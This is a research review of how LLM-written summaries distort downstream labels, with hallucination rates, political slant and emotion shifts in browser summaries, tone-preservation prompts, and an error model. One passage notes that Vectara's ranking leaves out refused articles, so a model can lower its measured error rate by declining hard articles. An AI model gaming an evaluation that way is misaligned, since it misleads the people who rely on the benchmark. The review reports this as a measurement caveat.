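| Fabrication | Contradicts the documents or has no support in them | 0–9% |

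A bullet point could have several errors, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Only the last two types are hallucinations in the sense used here. Belem and colleagues concluded that the models were fairly faithful to the documents, which is very different from "75% hallucinated".

In another experiment, they asked the models about a subtopic that the documents did not discuss and told them to reply "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in up to 79% of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, correctly declining about 71% of the time on news. All the models declined less often as the number of documents grew. Pipelines that fill in a record carry the same risk, because a model given a required field for injuries may invent an entry when the source doesn't mention any.

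In another experiment, the models were asked to include only facts that appeared in more than one document. The hallucination rate for news rose by about 10 percentage points, mainly because the models included facts that appeared in only one. Any design that asks a summariser to keep only what several outlets have confirmed could have the same problem.

All five models are now old, and the absolute rates are of historical interest.

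### Overconfident interpretation

The newsroom test by Hagar and colleagues used models from mid-2025 and real documents: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They put five questions, from very broad to very specific, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT with GPT-5, and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's documents. Each tool answered the questions using sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which could not accept 300. One researcher then checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence.

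Twelve answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM. Hagar and colleagues suggest that NotebookLM's citations kept it closer to the documents. They acknowledge that they could not isolate the cause because they compared whole products, and two errors in 15 answers are too few for a precise comparison.

An answer with one hallucination usually had more, and the 12 flawed answers contained about 36 hallucinations. Half were moderate, meaning clearly false but plausible, and five were "alarming". In one of those five, ChatGPT described a possible TikTok ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an explanation absent from the document it cited.

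The tools' answers included several made-up quotations and one wrongly expanded acronym, but few invented names or numbers. Most errors were interpretations, in which the tools described a document's purpose or audience without evidence or presented a person's claim as a general fact. For example, one answer stated a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok, given at a hearing, as undisputed fact. Hagar and colleagues call this "attribution drift". A check limited to names and numbers can miss this error because those details may all be correct.

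### Recent error rates

Published hallucination rates differ partly because the studies count different things. Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software, runs a public ranking of models that summarise articles. In late 2025 it introduced a harder version with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a second ranking, which uses FaithJudge, an LLM judge given human-marked examples of hallucinations. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives results for selected models.

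| Study | Unit counted | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues | One bullet point | No match with the expected facts, even if true | Up to 45% for news |
| Vectara | One summary | The detector's score is below 0.5 out of 1 | 3.3% for the best model, over 10% for several others |
| *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* | One summary, answer or text written from data | The LLM judge finds a hallucination | 6.3% to 20.7% for selected models |
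| EBU | One answer to a news question | A journalist finds a significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| Hagar and colleagues | One answer about a set of documents | At least one hallucination of any severity | 30% |

Vectara's test most closely resembles a summarise-then-classify pipeline. Each model is prompted to use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary to at most a fifth of the original length. The small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%, so strong reasoning did not guarantee a faithful summary. Rates were higher for longer articles and for complex material such as technical manuals, which suggests that the risk for an average short news report is lower than these overall rates.

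Vectara's ranking relies on a detector to identify errors, and detectors make mistakes, as the section on checking summaries discusses. The ranking also leaves out articles that a model declined to summarise, so a model can get a lower error rate by refusing hard articles, though Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

The EBU's 20% figure comes from 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. The better-known figure of 45% covers significant problems of any kind, including missing context and poor sourcing. Sourcing problems alone affected 31% of answers. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. The assistants had to find their own sources, so part of the 20% reflects bad searching and outdated pages. A pipeline that supplies the right article would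 avoid some of those errors.

In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% in December 2024 to 25% about six months later, although the two rounds used somewhat different methods and product versions. News coverage was still quoting the EBU's 2025 results in July 2026, as in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Newer models have since replaced the ones in all these tests, so the rates are better evidence of which conditions cause errors than of how often the best model of late 2026 makes them.

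Error rates per sentence look lower than error rates per summary, even when the summaries are identical. The section on tone and political slant covers a study that rated browser summaries sentence by sentence. If each sentence has an independent 2% chance of containing an error, a five-sentence summary has about a 10% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98⁵), and a ten-sentence summary about 18%. Errors that cluster, as they did in the newsroom test, would affect fewer summaries than this calculation predicts, but each affected summary would contain more of them.

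### Errors that change a label

None of these rates measures how often a label is wrong. Many hallucinations don't affect the evidence for a label, but even a one-word change can alter the category. The correct labels for the Port Ellery report are level 3 for physical harm and "AI" for the cause. Suppose a summary of the report is accurate except for one of the following changes.

| Change in the summary | Kind of error | Physical harm | Cause |
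|---|---|---|---|
| Police are investigating the operator | Unsupported addition | 3 | AI |
| The man who died was 61 | Wrong number | 3 | AI |
| All four people died | Wrong number | 3 | AI |
| The bus driver misread the sign | Wrong entity | 3 | **Human** |
| The man of 71 is recovering in hospital | Contradiction | **2** | AI |

A rate per summary would count all five as equally hallucinated, but only the last two change a label. The largest factual error, three extra deaths, does not change the severity score because level 3 covers 1 to 99 deaths, though it would matter a great deal to a project that adds up deaths. The seemingly minor error of inventing a driver removes the AI from the event, so a database of AI incidents might exclude the crash. A model could easily make this error, since most buses have drivers.

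A hallucination rate can be much higher than the rate of label errors that hallucinations cause. If 10% of summaries contain a hallucination and one in five of those alters the fact that decides the label, hallucinations would put at most 2% of labels at risk. Omissions would put more labels at risk, but the faithfulness rates don't include them.

The risk also depends on the label. If the pattern in the newsroom test holds more widely, a severity score based on a stated number of injuries is safer than a label for cause, blame or political position, which depends on who claimed what. Judging by the EBU's earthquake question, death tolls in developing stories may be an exception, because the model has to choose between figures from different days.

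## Changes of tone, framing and political slant

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still receive a different label from its source text. The labels most at risk describe how a text is written. Sentiment is a text's overall positive or negative tone, stance is its attitude towards a particular person, party or policy, and slant is its left or right political leaning. All three depend on framing, which is the writer's choice of emphasis and wording.

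Suppose a classifier has to decide whether the Port Ellery report is for or against the bus trial. The report gives one critic and one supporter, so a reviewer would probably choose "neutral". Three faithful summaries could lead to three different labels:

| Summary | Likely stance on the trial |
|---|---|
| A driverless bus hit four people, one of whom died. A councillor called the trial "a reckless experiment on the public". | Against |
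| A driverless bus hit four people, one of whom died. Opinion on the trial is divided. | Neutral |
| After a fatal crash, a passengers' group defended a driverless bus trial, saying it had halved waiting times. | For |

All three would still give the correct score of 3 for physical harm.

Summarisers can easily drop quotations, because a paraphrase such as "a councillor criticised the trial" reports the same event as a quoted insult in fewer words. They may also replace loaded words with general ones, or keep one side's argument and drop the other's. Whether these changes are errors depends on what the label measures. Severity can be scored without most commentary, but a project that measures how hostile news coverage has become needs it.

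### The audit of three AI browsers

Several web browsers can now summarise the page a user has open, using a built-in function. Xia, Batorski and colleagues tested three of these browsers in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (July 2026): Google Chrome, which uses Gemini; Microsoft Edge, which uses Copilot; and Perplexity's Comet. They collected political articles published between January 2024 and June 2025 by 15 US news outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In February and March 2026, a program opened each article in each browser and requested a summary in the default way. The final sample had 13,777 articles and 41,331 summaries. It excluded Breitbart and ZeroHedge because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages.

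To measure accuracy, GPT-5.5 compared every sentence of each summary with the article. One unsupported detail was enough to make a sentence unverifiable.

| Browser | Sentences supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |
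| Average | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% | 26.5% |

Edge had the best sentences on average, but Comet produced far more summaries without a fault. Accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's politics.

An annotator read 880 sentences from 90 summaries and found 163 that the article contradicted or did not fully support, though many of the faults were small. Of these sentences, 38 contained correct background knowledge or material from elsewhere on the web page. Nine contained made-up claims, each in a different summary, so one summary in ten had one. The largest group, 51 sentences, attributed a claim to the wrong person or group, often because the model had merged two people's statements.

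These figures leave out a serious failure in which Chrome sometimes wrote a plausible summary of an article it could not read because a human-verification test blocked the page. Xia and colleagues found these cases by taking screenshots and discarded more than 600 Chrome summaries. A pipeline without such a check would have classified them like any others.

### Slant, stance and emotion

The audit also tested directly for label flips, where the same classifier labels a summary differently from the full text. GPT-5.2 rated slant on a five-point scale from far left to far right. It rated stance towards each of the two main US parties as negative, neutral or positive, and anger and fear as absent, moderate or strong. A smaller model, trained on news posts, marked each text as negative or not negative.

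| Measure | Reduced, among articles that had it | Introduced, among articles that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological slant | 30.8% | 2.6% in each direction |
| Stance towards a party | 33.0% | 1.6% in each direction |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The figures for introduced slant and stance are averages of two directions. In total, 5.3% of articles without a slant received a slanted summary.

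Summaries often introduced fear by removing the text that softened a threat. One article discussed promised payments to Americans from government savings over 20 paragraphs, with calculations and quotations from both sides. The summaries opened with the claim that the payments would almost certainly never come. Another article began with a fire being brought under control and then described how it started. The summaries put the outbreak first, and the fear rating rose although the facts were the same. For articles on immigration, the browsers introduced fear in 22% of those that had none and reduced it in 17% of those that had some, but the difference was not statistically significant.

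Xia and colleagues sometimes use "reduced" to mean that articles receive "neutral summaries" and sometimes to mean only that the summaries are more neutral than the articles. Their label counts show that the second meaning is correct. GPT-5.2 found anger in 8,198 articles and in an average of 4,321 summaries per browser. About 128 of those summaries came from articles without anger (2.3% of 5,579), so about 4,193 angry articles (51%) had summaries that kept at least some anger. The other 49% had summaries with none. The remaining seven percentage points of the 56.1% counted as reduced come from articles whose anger fell from strong to moderate in the summary.

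The distinction matters most for fear. By the same calculation, only about 13% of fearful articles have a summary without fear, compared with the 21.2% in the table. A pipeline that records only whether an emotion is present would therefore have a lower rate of changed labels than the reported rates. For slant, the figure is about 28%, close to the reported rate, because few articles had a strong slant that could become a moderate one.

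Negativity has only two values, so its rates convert directly into counts. The classifier marked 6,759 articles as negative and 7,018 as not negative. For an average browser, the rates in the table give this confusion matrix:

| | Summary negative | Summary not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article negative | 4,407 | 2,352 | 6,759 |
| Article not negative | 618 | 6,400 | 7,018 |
| Total | 5,025 | 8,752 | 13,777 |

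A count based on the summaries would put negative coverage at 36% of articles instead of 49%. About 2,970 articles, more than a fifth of the sample, would have a different label, but the number labelled negative would fall by only 1,734 because the changes partly cancel out.

### Differences between browsers and parties

The averages do not show the large differences between the browsers. The next table shows how many of the 13,777 texts the classifiers gave each label, based on the articles and on each browser's summaries.

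| Label | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 2,182 | 2,294 | 2,666 |
| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 1,292 | 2,133 | 2,469 |
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 470 | 652 | 717 |
| Unfavourable to Republicans | 4,203 | 3,371 | 3,391 | 3,569 |
| Some anger | 8,198 | 2,788 | 4,582 | 5,592 |

There were about 1.2 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, but classifying Edge's summaries of the same articles would give a ratio of about 1.7. Edge reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. The rates were similar for both sides in Chrome (28% of right-leaning articles and 30% of left-leaning ones) and Comet (19% and 21%).

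All three browsers softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. On average, 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans received a less favourable summary, while 22.6% of unfavourable articles received a less critical one. The rates for Democrats were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%.

This does not necessarily mean that the models favour Democrats. Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles with their summaries and found that praise often lay in positive wording or one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses. Criticism was more often the substance of the article, so it remained in the summary. Criticism of Democrats was also often a secondary theme in an article that praised Republicans: 27% of articles unfavourable to Democrats were favourable to Republicans, while 14% of those unfavourable to Republicans were favourable to Democrats. Twenty articles is a small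 sample, but the explanation is consistent with the general tendency of summarising to remove side themes before main ones.

It does not fully explain Edge's summaries. Edge usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary", but in 3.5% of cases it replaced "concise" with "neutral". The share was 6.6% for articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% for those favourable to Democrats. Edge also tended to describe an article's topic instead of its argument. Where Comet reported that an article argued against blaming Donald Trump for something, Edge wrote that the article discussed whether he was responsible. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may soften pro-Republican content more strongly.

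The direction of political drift also varies. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) studied 20,344 US news articles on five divisive issues and found that summaries by several well-known models leaned towards the Democrats, most strongly on gun control. In the browser audit, summaries about guns were among those that moved furthest to the right, while summaries about immigration and gender moved left. The studies used different models and measures, so a correction estimated from one study could make another pipeline's labels worse.

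### How much of the change is classifier noise

Some of these shifts may be classifier errors rather than changes in the text. Xia and colleagues compared the automatic labels with a human annotator's for 25 articles and their 75 summaries. The labels matched in 74% of cases for fear, 80% for slant and for anger, 82% for stance towards Republicans, 85% for negativity and 92% for stance towards Democrats. With only 100 texts, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Some texts are also hard for people to label, since two annotators agreed on only 79% of the slant labels.

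Random errors alone can make extreme texts look milder when someone measures them again. Suppose 100 of 1,000 articles are slanted, their summaries preserve every slant, and a classifier mislabels a random 10% of texts each time. It labels 180 articles as slanted, of which 90 are slanted and 90 are neutral. When it classifies the summaries of those 180, it labels as slanted 81 from the 90 slanted articles but only nine from the 90 neutral ones. Half of the 180 articles now seem to have a neutral summary, although the summaries didn't change the slant of any article.

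The same errors also make 90 of the 820 articles that first appeared neutral now appear slanted. The same number moved the other way, but 90 is only 11% of this much larger group. Noise can therefore produce a high rate of "reduced" and a low rate of "introduced", especially for a rare label. Comparing the numbers of articles is safer than comparing the percentages, because noise moves about equal numbers in both directions if the classifier makes the same kinds of error on articles and summaries.

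By this test, noise does not explain most of the fall in negativity. About 2,352 articles lost the negative label and 618 gained it. Noise could explain at most roughly 618 changes in each direction, which leaves a net loss of 1,734 articles, or 26% of the negative ones. For slant, the net loss is about 1,050 articles, or 19% of the slanted ones, well below the reported 30.8%.

The number of slanted labels fell by 36% in Edge and 18% in Chrome, but by only 5% in Comet. Comet reduced the slant of 19% of right-leaning articles, yet the number of right-leaning labels only fell from 2,477 to 2,469, so almost as many articles must have entered that category as left it. Random error or real changes in both directions could produce this pattern.

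Neutral articles mostly kept their labels, which is further evidence that the noise is limited. If the negativity classifier's 15% errors on articles and summaries were independent, about a quarter of the articles it marked as not negative would have received a negative summary label, but only 8.8% did. The classifier probably makes many of the same mistakes on an article and its summary, because they share the wording that misleads it. Similarly, 94.7% of articles without a slant kept their neutral label.

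This test would not detect a systematic error, such as a classifier that might treat any short, flat text as neutral. The slant prompt also instructed GPT-5.2 to ignore viewpoints that an author "merely quotes, paraphrases, or describes". An opinion column expresses its author's own view, but a summary that begins "The article argues" only describes that view. Under this rule, "centre" can be the correct label for the summary even when the column has a clear slant. Builders who use such a rule need to tell the classifier whether to judge the summary or the original text.

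### The 2025 study of framing

An earlier study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), tested models that are now outdated. GPT-3.5 Turbo, two small Llama 3 models and Phi-3 mini summarised 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 product reviews, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed between source and summary in 21.86% of cases on average. The comparison with noise also helps interpret this figure.

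In one example, a customer liked a tablet's apps and appearance but returned it because it had too little storage. GPT-4o-mini classified the review as neutral and the summary as negative. The summary mentioned the return and nearly every complaint, but left out that the customer still enjoyed the tablet most of the time.

Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral. In the interviews, 8.9% to 13.1% of summaries moved from negative to neutral, 7.3% to 8.6% moved from neutral to negative, and few switched between positive and negative. Because the rates were similar in both directions, noise could explain many of the changes.

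A rougher check uses the reviews, where GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings in 92% of 500 cases. If it made independent errors on 8% of sources and 8% of summaries, the two labels would differ about 15% of the time even without a change of framing. Three of the four models had measured rates of changed framing between 14.5% and 16.0% on reviews, while Phi-3 mini clearly did worse, at 34.5%. Labeling errors don't explain all of the changes, because the summaries moved from positive to neutral more often than the reverse, but 21.86% is probably too high an estimate of real changes in framing.

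Alessa and colleagues also measured how often summaries relied too heavily on the opening of the source. They divided each source into thirds and used embeddings to compare each third with the summary. They counted a summary as over-reliant if its similarity to the first third was more than 0.05 higher than its similarity to the middle third. On average, 5.94% of summaries met this definition. Some of these may be good summaries of sources that put their main point first.

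Telling the model to be unbiased did not solve the problem. On reviews, one such prompt barely changed Llama 3 8B's rate of changed labels, which went from 14.5% to 15.2%. The rate of over-reliance on openings rose from 7.0% to 22.9%, even though the prompt included an instruction not to omit the middle.

### Labels of left, centre and right

Newer models also tend towards the centre when they assign labels. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine LLMs on 12,000 news articles, split equally between left, centre and right. The most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was correct 48% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. All the commercial models chose "centre" too often.

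The models then summarised a separate set of 1,000 articles in about 100 tokens each, and Gemini 3 Pro judged the summaries' slant. When the models were told to be faithful, the summary's label matched the article's reference label only about 38% to 44% of the time. The judge was not much better with the full text, so this low match rate does not show a severe loss of slant. Its kappa on full articles was 0.205, which for three equally common labels means an accuracy of about 47%. Summarising might therefore have lowered accuracy by only about three to nine percentage points, and this estimate compares summaries and full texts from different sets of articles.

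The judge, Gemini, did much better when the slant was obvious. When Kennedy and colleagues told Grok 4 to write summaries from the left or the right, Gemini recognised the slant in 95% of the left-leaning summaries and 83% of the right-leaning ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 85% and 61%. Gemini labelled most of the summaries it misjudged "centre". In a summarise-then-classify pipeline, the first model may soften a slant, which could make the second more likely to choose "centre". Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious about politics, but they did not test this explanation.

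Reference labels can also describe the publisher more than the article. Park and Kim (2025) used the same AllSides collection in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* and note that its labels are assigned by outlet. A neutral report in a right-leaning newspaper may then be labelled right-leaning, and a model that reasonably calls it neutral is marked wrong.

Park and Kim's main experiment showed that an outlet's name can change the label a model gives. They presented the same articles with no outlet name and then with the names of nine real outlets, such as The Guardian and Fox News. All six main models shifted their labels toward the named outlet's known politics. Articles with little slant of their own were more affected. Invented names had similar effects if they sounded political. Changing the name also altered the sentiment of the models' summaries.

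A summary that opens with "Fox News reports" gives the classifier the outlet's name but omits much of the article text that could outweigh that cue. The browser audit found a pattern consistent with this effect. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received a right-leaning summary and 1% a left-leaning one. Among neutral articles from left-leaning outlets, 6% received a left-leaning summary and almost none a right-leaning one. Xia and colleagues point out that real differences between the articles could also explain this. Removing outlet names before summarization and classification would be a simple way to test which explanation is right.

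### Asking the summariser to keep the tone

One obvious remedy for lost tone is to ask the model to preserve it. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) tested this for moral framing, the use of language that presents something as right or wrong. The test used 60 news articles from a set of 400 in which people had marked the morally loaded words. Each summary had a limit of 200 words. The human ratings below are for Llama 3 70B, which is now an old model.

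The researchers compared five prompts. The plain prompt only asked for a summary, and the direct prompt also asked the model to preserve the author's moral framing. The third had the model list the loaded words itself before writing the summary. The fourth supplied a list from a small classifier trained on the human markings, and the fifth supplied a list from the human markings themselves. Eight media and communication researchers then rated summaries of 24 articles from 1 to 5 on how well they preserved the framing.

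| Prompt | Expert rating | Quotations per summary | Share of expert comments about added moral framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.83 | 1.15 | 2.6% |
| Direct | 3.46 | 1.32 | 14.3% |
| Model lists the words first | 3.67 | 3.98 | 23.4% |
| List from people | 3.71 | 3.30 | 16.7% |
| List from a classifier | 3.96 | 3.37 | 2.4% |

The articles contained 4.27 quotations on average, and the plain summaries lost almost three-quarters of them. Quotations made up 9% of the articles' text but contained 16% of the loaded words, which helps explain why losing them changes the tone. The plain summaries kept about six of the roughly 19 loaded words per article.

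All four alternatives scored significantly higher than the plain prompt, but with only 24 articles, the differences among the four could be due to chance. Ratings by 62 paid crowd workers were closer together, ranging from 3.15 for the plain prompt to 3.40 for the classifier's list. In these ratings, only the two supplied lists scored significantly higher than the plain prompt.

The last column of the table shows that comments about added moral language were much more common for the simpler remedies, the direct prompt and the model's own list, than for the plain prompt. The percentages are shares of the experts' comments on differences between summaries, so they do not mean that 23.4% of summaries contained added moral language. One expert objected that a summary called some news "a blow for the Trump campaign" when the article had not. An instruction to keep the tone can thus lead a model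 to replace a lost judgement with an invented one, and a stance classifier cannot tell which judgements came from the source.

Words taken from the source can still mislead. In one article, protesters called an American decision "very regrettable" and described the country's stand as negative. A summary quoted "regrettable" and "negative" separately, as if both were terms of condemnation. The model's own lists of loaded words matched the human markings poorly, with an F1 score of 22.3 out of 100, compared with 47.2 for the trained classifier.

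Ordinary quality scores did not reveal any of this. Liscio and colleagues found that the crowd workers' ratings did not correlate significantly with automatic measures of factual consistency, or even with the number of loaded words a summary kept. Unlike the simple prompts, the most successful one needed a classifier trained on 340 articles that people had marked word by word.

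## How a flawed summary produces a wrong label

A classifier can reach the right label from a flawed summary, as it did despite the misread word "casualties" in the Port Ellery case, and it can reach the wrong label from a perfect one. The harm from summarising therefore depends on how often summaries misstate or omit evidence and how much worse the classifier performs when they do.

### A simple error model

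Let a be the share of summaries that omit, falsify or weaken the label-relevant evidence. Let e1 be the classifier's error rate on those damaged summaries and e0 its error rate on the intact ones. The error rate of the whole pipeline is then:

error = a × e1 + (1 − a) × e0

Suppose a pipeline labels 1,000 reports from their summaries, 8% of which are damaged. If it mislabels 60% of the reports with damaged summaries and 10% of those with intact ones, the 80 damaged summaries produce 48 wrong labels and the 920 intact ones produce 92. The overall error rate is 14%, and about two-thirds of the errors come from intact summaries. Preventing damage alone could therefore lower the error rate to 10% at best.

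If the classifier would also mislabel 10% of the full reports, summarising adds four percentage points of error, which is a × (e1 − e0). The next table shows the total for other values.

| Change to the pipeline | a | e1 | e0 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.140 |
| Half as many damaged summaries | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.120 |
| Intact summaries are easier to label | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.094 |
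| Easier to label, but more of them damaged | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.160 |

In the third row, the pipeline's error rate is below the 10% rate for full reports, even though it damages as many summaries as before. With a and e1 at their original values, summarising produces fewer errors than using full reports only if e0 is below about 0.057.

Each label has its own value of a, because the same summary can be damaged for severity and intact for topic. A published hallucination rate therefore can't be used as the value of a. The value of e1 is usually below 1, because a text often contains other clues to the right label and a classifier sometimes guesses correctly.

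Reports with complicated evidence are probably harder both to summarise and to classify, so when researchers estimate e1 from real data, some of the errors they count would have happened with the full text too. To isolate the effect of summarising, they have to label each text twice, once from the full version and once from the summary.

### When a shorter text is easier to label

Summarising can lower e0 by removing material that interferes with classification. *98× Faster LLM Routing Without a Dedicated GPU* (2026) describes software that sorts requests by subject before passing them to a suitable model. Deleting the less informative parts of long inputs raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 61.2%, and its accuracy at spotting personal information from 78.5% to 92.4%. But the test's 384 cases all came from eight Wikipedia articles, and the method deletes text instead of rewriting it, so it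 can't introduce paraphrasing errors.

LLM summaries had a similar effect in *ContextClaim* (2026), which tested classifiers that decide whether a statement makes a checkable claim. The classifiers received background passages from a search. On one dataset, the raw passages lowered Llama 3's accuracy by more than seven points when it had only a few labelled examples to learn from, and summarising the passages recovered most of the loss. In another set-up, raw passages raised the accuracy of Mistral, another model, by more than 11 points. The distracting material in this study came from the search, and a news article that is itself the text to be labelled probably contains less irrelevant material than search results do.

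On most datasets in *PoC* (2026), models performed better the more of the text they received. On one dataset, however, they performed best when the software kept about 43.5% of the text.

The effect of shortening a document also depends on the classifier's limits. *Efficient Zero-Shot Long Document Classification by Reducing Context Through Sentence Ranking* (2025) used classifiers trained only on short documents. They performed about as well on a long document's highest-ranked sentences as on the whole document, and sometimes better. Such classifiers have an extra reason to benefit from shorter input, because long documents are unlike their training data. A large LLM reading an ordinary news story does not have this problem.

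### Relevance judgements from summaries

To test a search system, researchers check whether the documents it returns are relevant to a query. Human assessors traditionally rate each document from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs could make these ratings from summaries. GPT-4o wrote two summaries of each document, one of about 80 tokens and one of about 120, without seeing the query. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B then rated the full documents and both sets of summaries, with the same instructions each time. The reference labels were the human assessors' ratings of the full documents.

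The table gives the results for a collection from 2020, with weighted kappa between each model and the assessors.

| Text rated | GPT-4o: rated irrelevant | GPT-4o: weighted kappa | Llama: rated irrelevant | Llama: weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 56.7% | 0.560 | 54.0% | 0.277 |
| 80-token summary | 60.6% | 0.561 | 30.0% | 0.245 |
| 120-token summary | 59.8% | 0.562 | 62.7% | 0.313 |

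The assessors rated 68.3% of the documents irrelevant. Summaries barely changed GPT-4o's agreement with them, either on this collection or on the two others, where its weighted kappa changed by at most 0.008. GPT-4o's share of irrelevant ratings rose by three to four percentage points, closer to the assessors' figure. Llama's share fell from 54.0% to 30.0% with the shorter summaries and rose to 62.7% with the longer ones.

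Agreement can hold steady while the distribution of labels shifts, because errors can change direction without changing in number. Suppose assessors rate 50 of 100 documents irrelevant and 50 relevant, and a model rates the same documents from the full text and from summaries:

| Assessors' rating | Full text: irrelevant | Full text: relevant | Summary: irrelevant | Summary: relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
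| Irrelevant (50) | 35 | 15 | 45 | 5 |
| Relevant (50) | 5 | 45 | 15 | 35 |

The model agrees with the assessors on 80 documents whether it reads the full text or the summaries, and kappa is 0.6 in both cases. But it labels 40 documents irrelevant from the full text and 60 from the summaries. With summaries, it wrongly labels ten fewer documents as relevant and ten more as irrelevant.

Krippendorff's alpha, a second agreement measure, can reveal some shifts because it treats the two raters as interchangeable and so drops when one uses a label much more often than the other. With the ratings reduced to relevant or irrelevant, Llama's kappa on the 80-token summaries was 0.215, but its alpha was 0.100. On the 120-token summaries, where Llama's share of irrelevant ratings was close to the assessors', the two measures were almost equal, at 0.291 and 0.289.

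Lost evidence probably doesn't explain Llama's swing between 30.0% and 62.7%. The documents in this collection were already short, and the two sets of summaries took about the same number of tokens to rate, 3.8 million each including the instructions. GPT-4o also rated the two sets almost identically. The small model was probably reacting to minor differences in wording. In terms of the error model, its e0 was unstable even where a was low.

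Comparisons between search systems changed less than the counts did. Mohtadi and colleagues used each set of ratings to rank the 59 systems that had searched the 2020 collection, then compared each ranking with one based on the assessors' ratings. On Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, GPT-4o's ranking scored 0.938 from full documents and 0.937 from 80-token summaries. Llama's results were erratic again, and on another measure of search quality its ranking scored 0.738 from full documents, 0.599 from the shorter summaries and 0.917 from the longer ones.

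They suggest that summaries may have helped by cutting distracting context. For GPT-4o, any such benefit was very small.

### Unchanged classifiers and medical videos

A shift in labels did far more harm in a study of medical misinformation, *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026). The study used 74 long Japanese videos about subjects such as cancer treatment and vaccines. One of the researchers had labelled 64 of them fake, meaning false or misleading in a way that could harm viewers' health, and ten real. The same LLM classified each video twice, once from the full transcript and once from a summary by Qwen2 7B, a small model, with the title and description provided both times.

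| Reference label | Full transcript: fake | Full transcript: real | Summary: fake | Summary: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake (64) | 63 | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| Real (10) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The summaries mainly made the classifier much more likely to answer "real". It labelled half of the harmful videos as real, and accuracy fell from 90.5% to 54.1%. But it also correctly identified eight of the real videos instead of four, so the average of its success rates on the two groups fell only from 69% to 65%.

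The effect of that shift on accuracy depends on the mix of real and fake videos. In this sample, always answering "fake" would have been right 86.5% of the time, so the full-transcript result is less impressive than it looks. If only 10% of videos were fake and the classifier's success rates stayed the same, it would mislabel about 54% of all videos from full transcripts and 23% from summaries. These figures are unreliable because the sample had only ten real videos, but they show why one accuracy score isn't enough to judge whether summarising is harmful.

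Wake and colleagues looked for the cause in the wording of the summaries. They found proportionally less emotional language, fewer conversational hedges, such as the Japanese equivalents of "maybe" and "kind of", and a larger share of institutional and technical terms. They suggest that this made misleading videos look more coherent and authoritative, but they did not test the explanation directly, for instance by rewriting the summaries in a more conversational style.

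Results from another of their methods support this. An LLM picked out medical sentences from the transcript and kept the original wording. In the eight videos that the researchers checked, it found only 23% of the relevant sentences. The classifier still missed only nine fake videos when given these extracts, compared with 32 when given the summaries. Keeping the speaker's own words seems to have helped even when most of the relevant speech was missing. A summary can therefore weaken the evidence for this label even when all its claims are accurate, as it can for the slant and emotion labels in the previous section.

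### Flips and rereading noise

An LLM may give a different answer when it reads the same text again, so some label flips would happen even without a summary. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this noise separately. Two LLMs labelled 300 sections from the quarterly filings of large US companies and 297 earnings call transcripts as bearish, neutral or bullish. GPT-5.4 mini then condensed the texts to less than 5% of their length, and the same two models labelled the summaries.

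On average, the label changed for 31.5% of the filings after summarising, compared with 7.0% when the models reread the original. For the calls, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%. Variation between readings therefore accounts for only a small part of the changes. In a smaller test with limits from five to 40 bullet points, the rate of label changes stayed well above the rereading rate at every length, so allowing longer summaries did not remove the problem.

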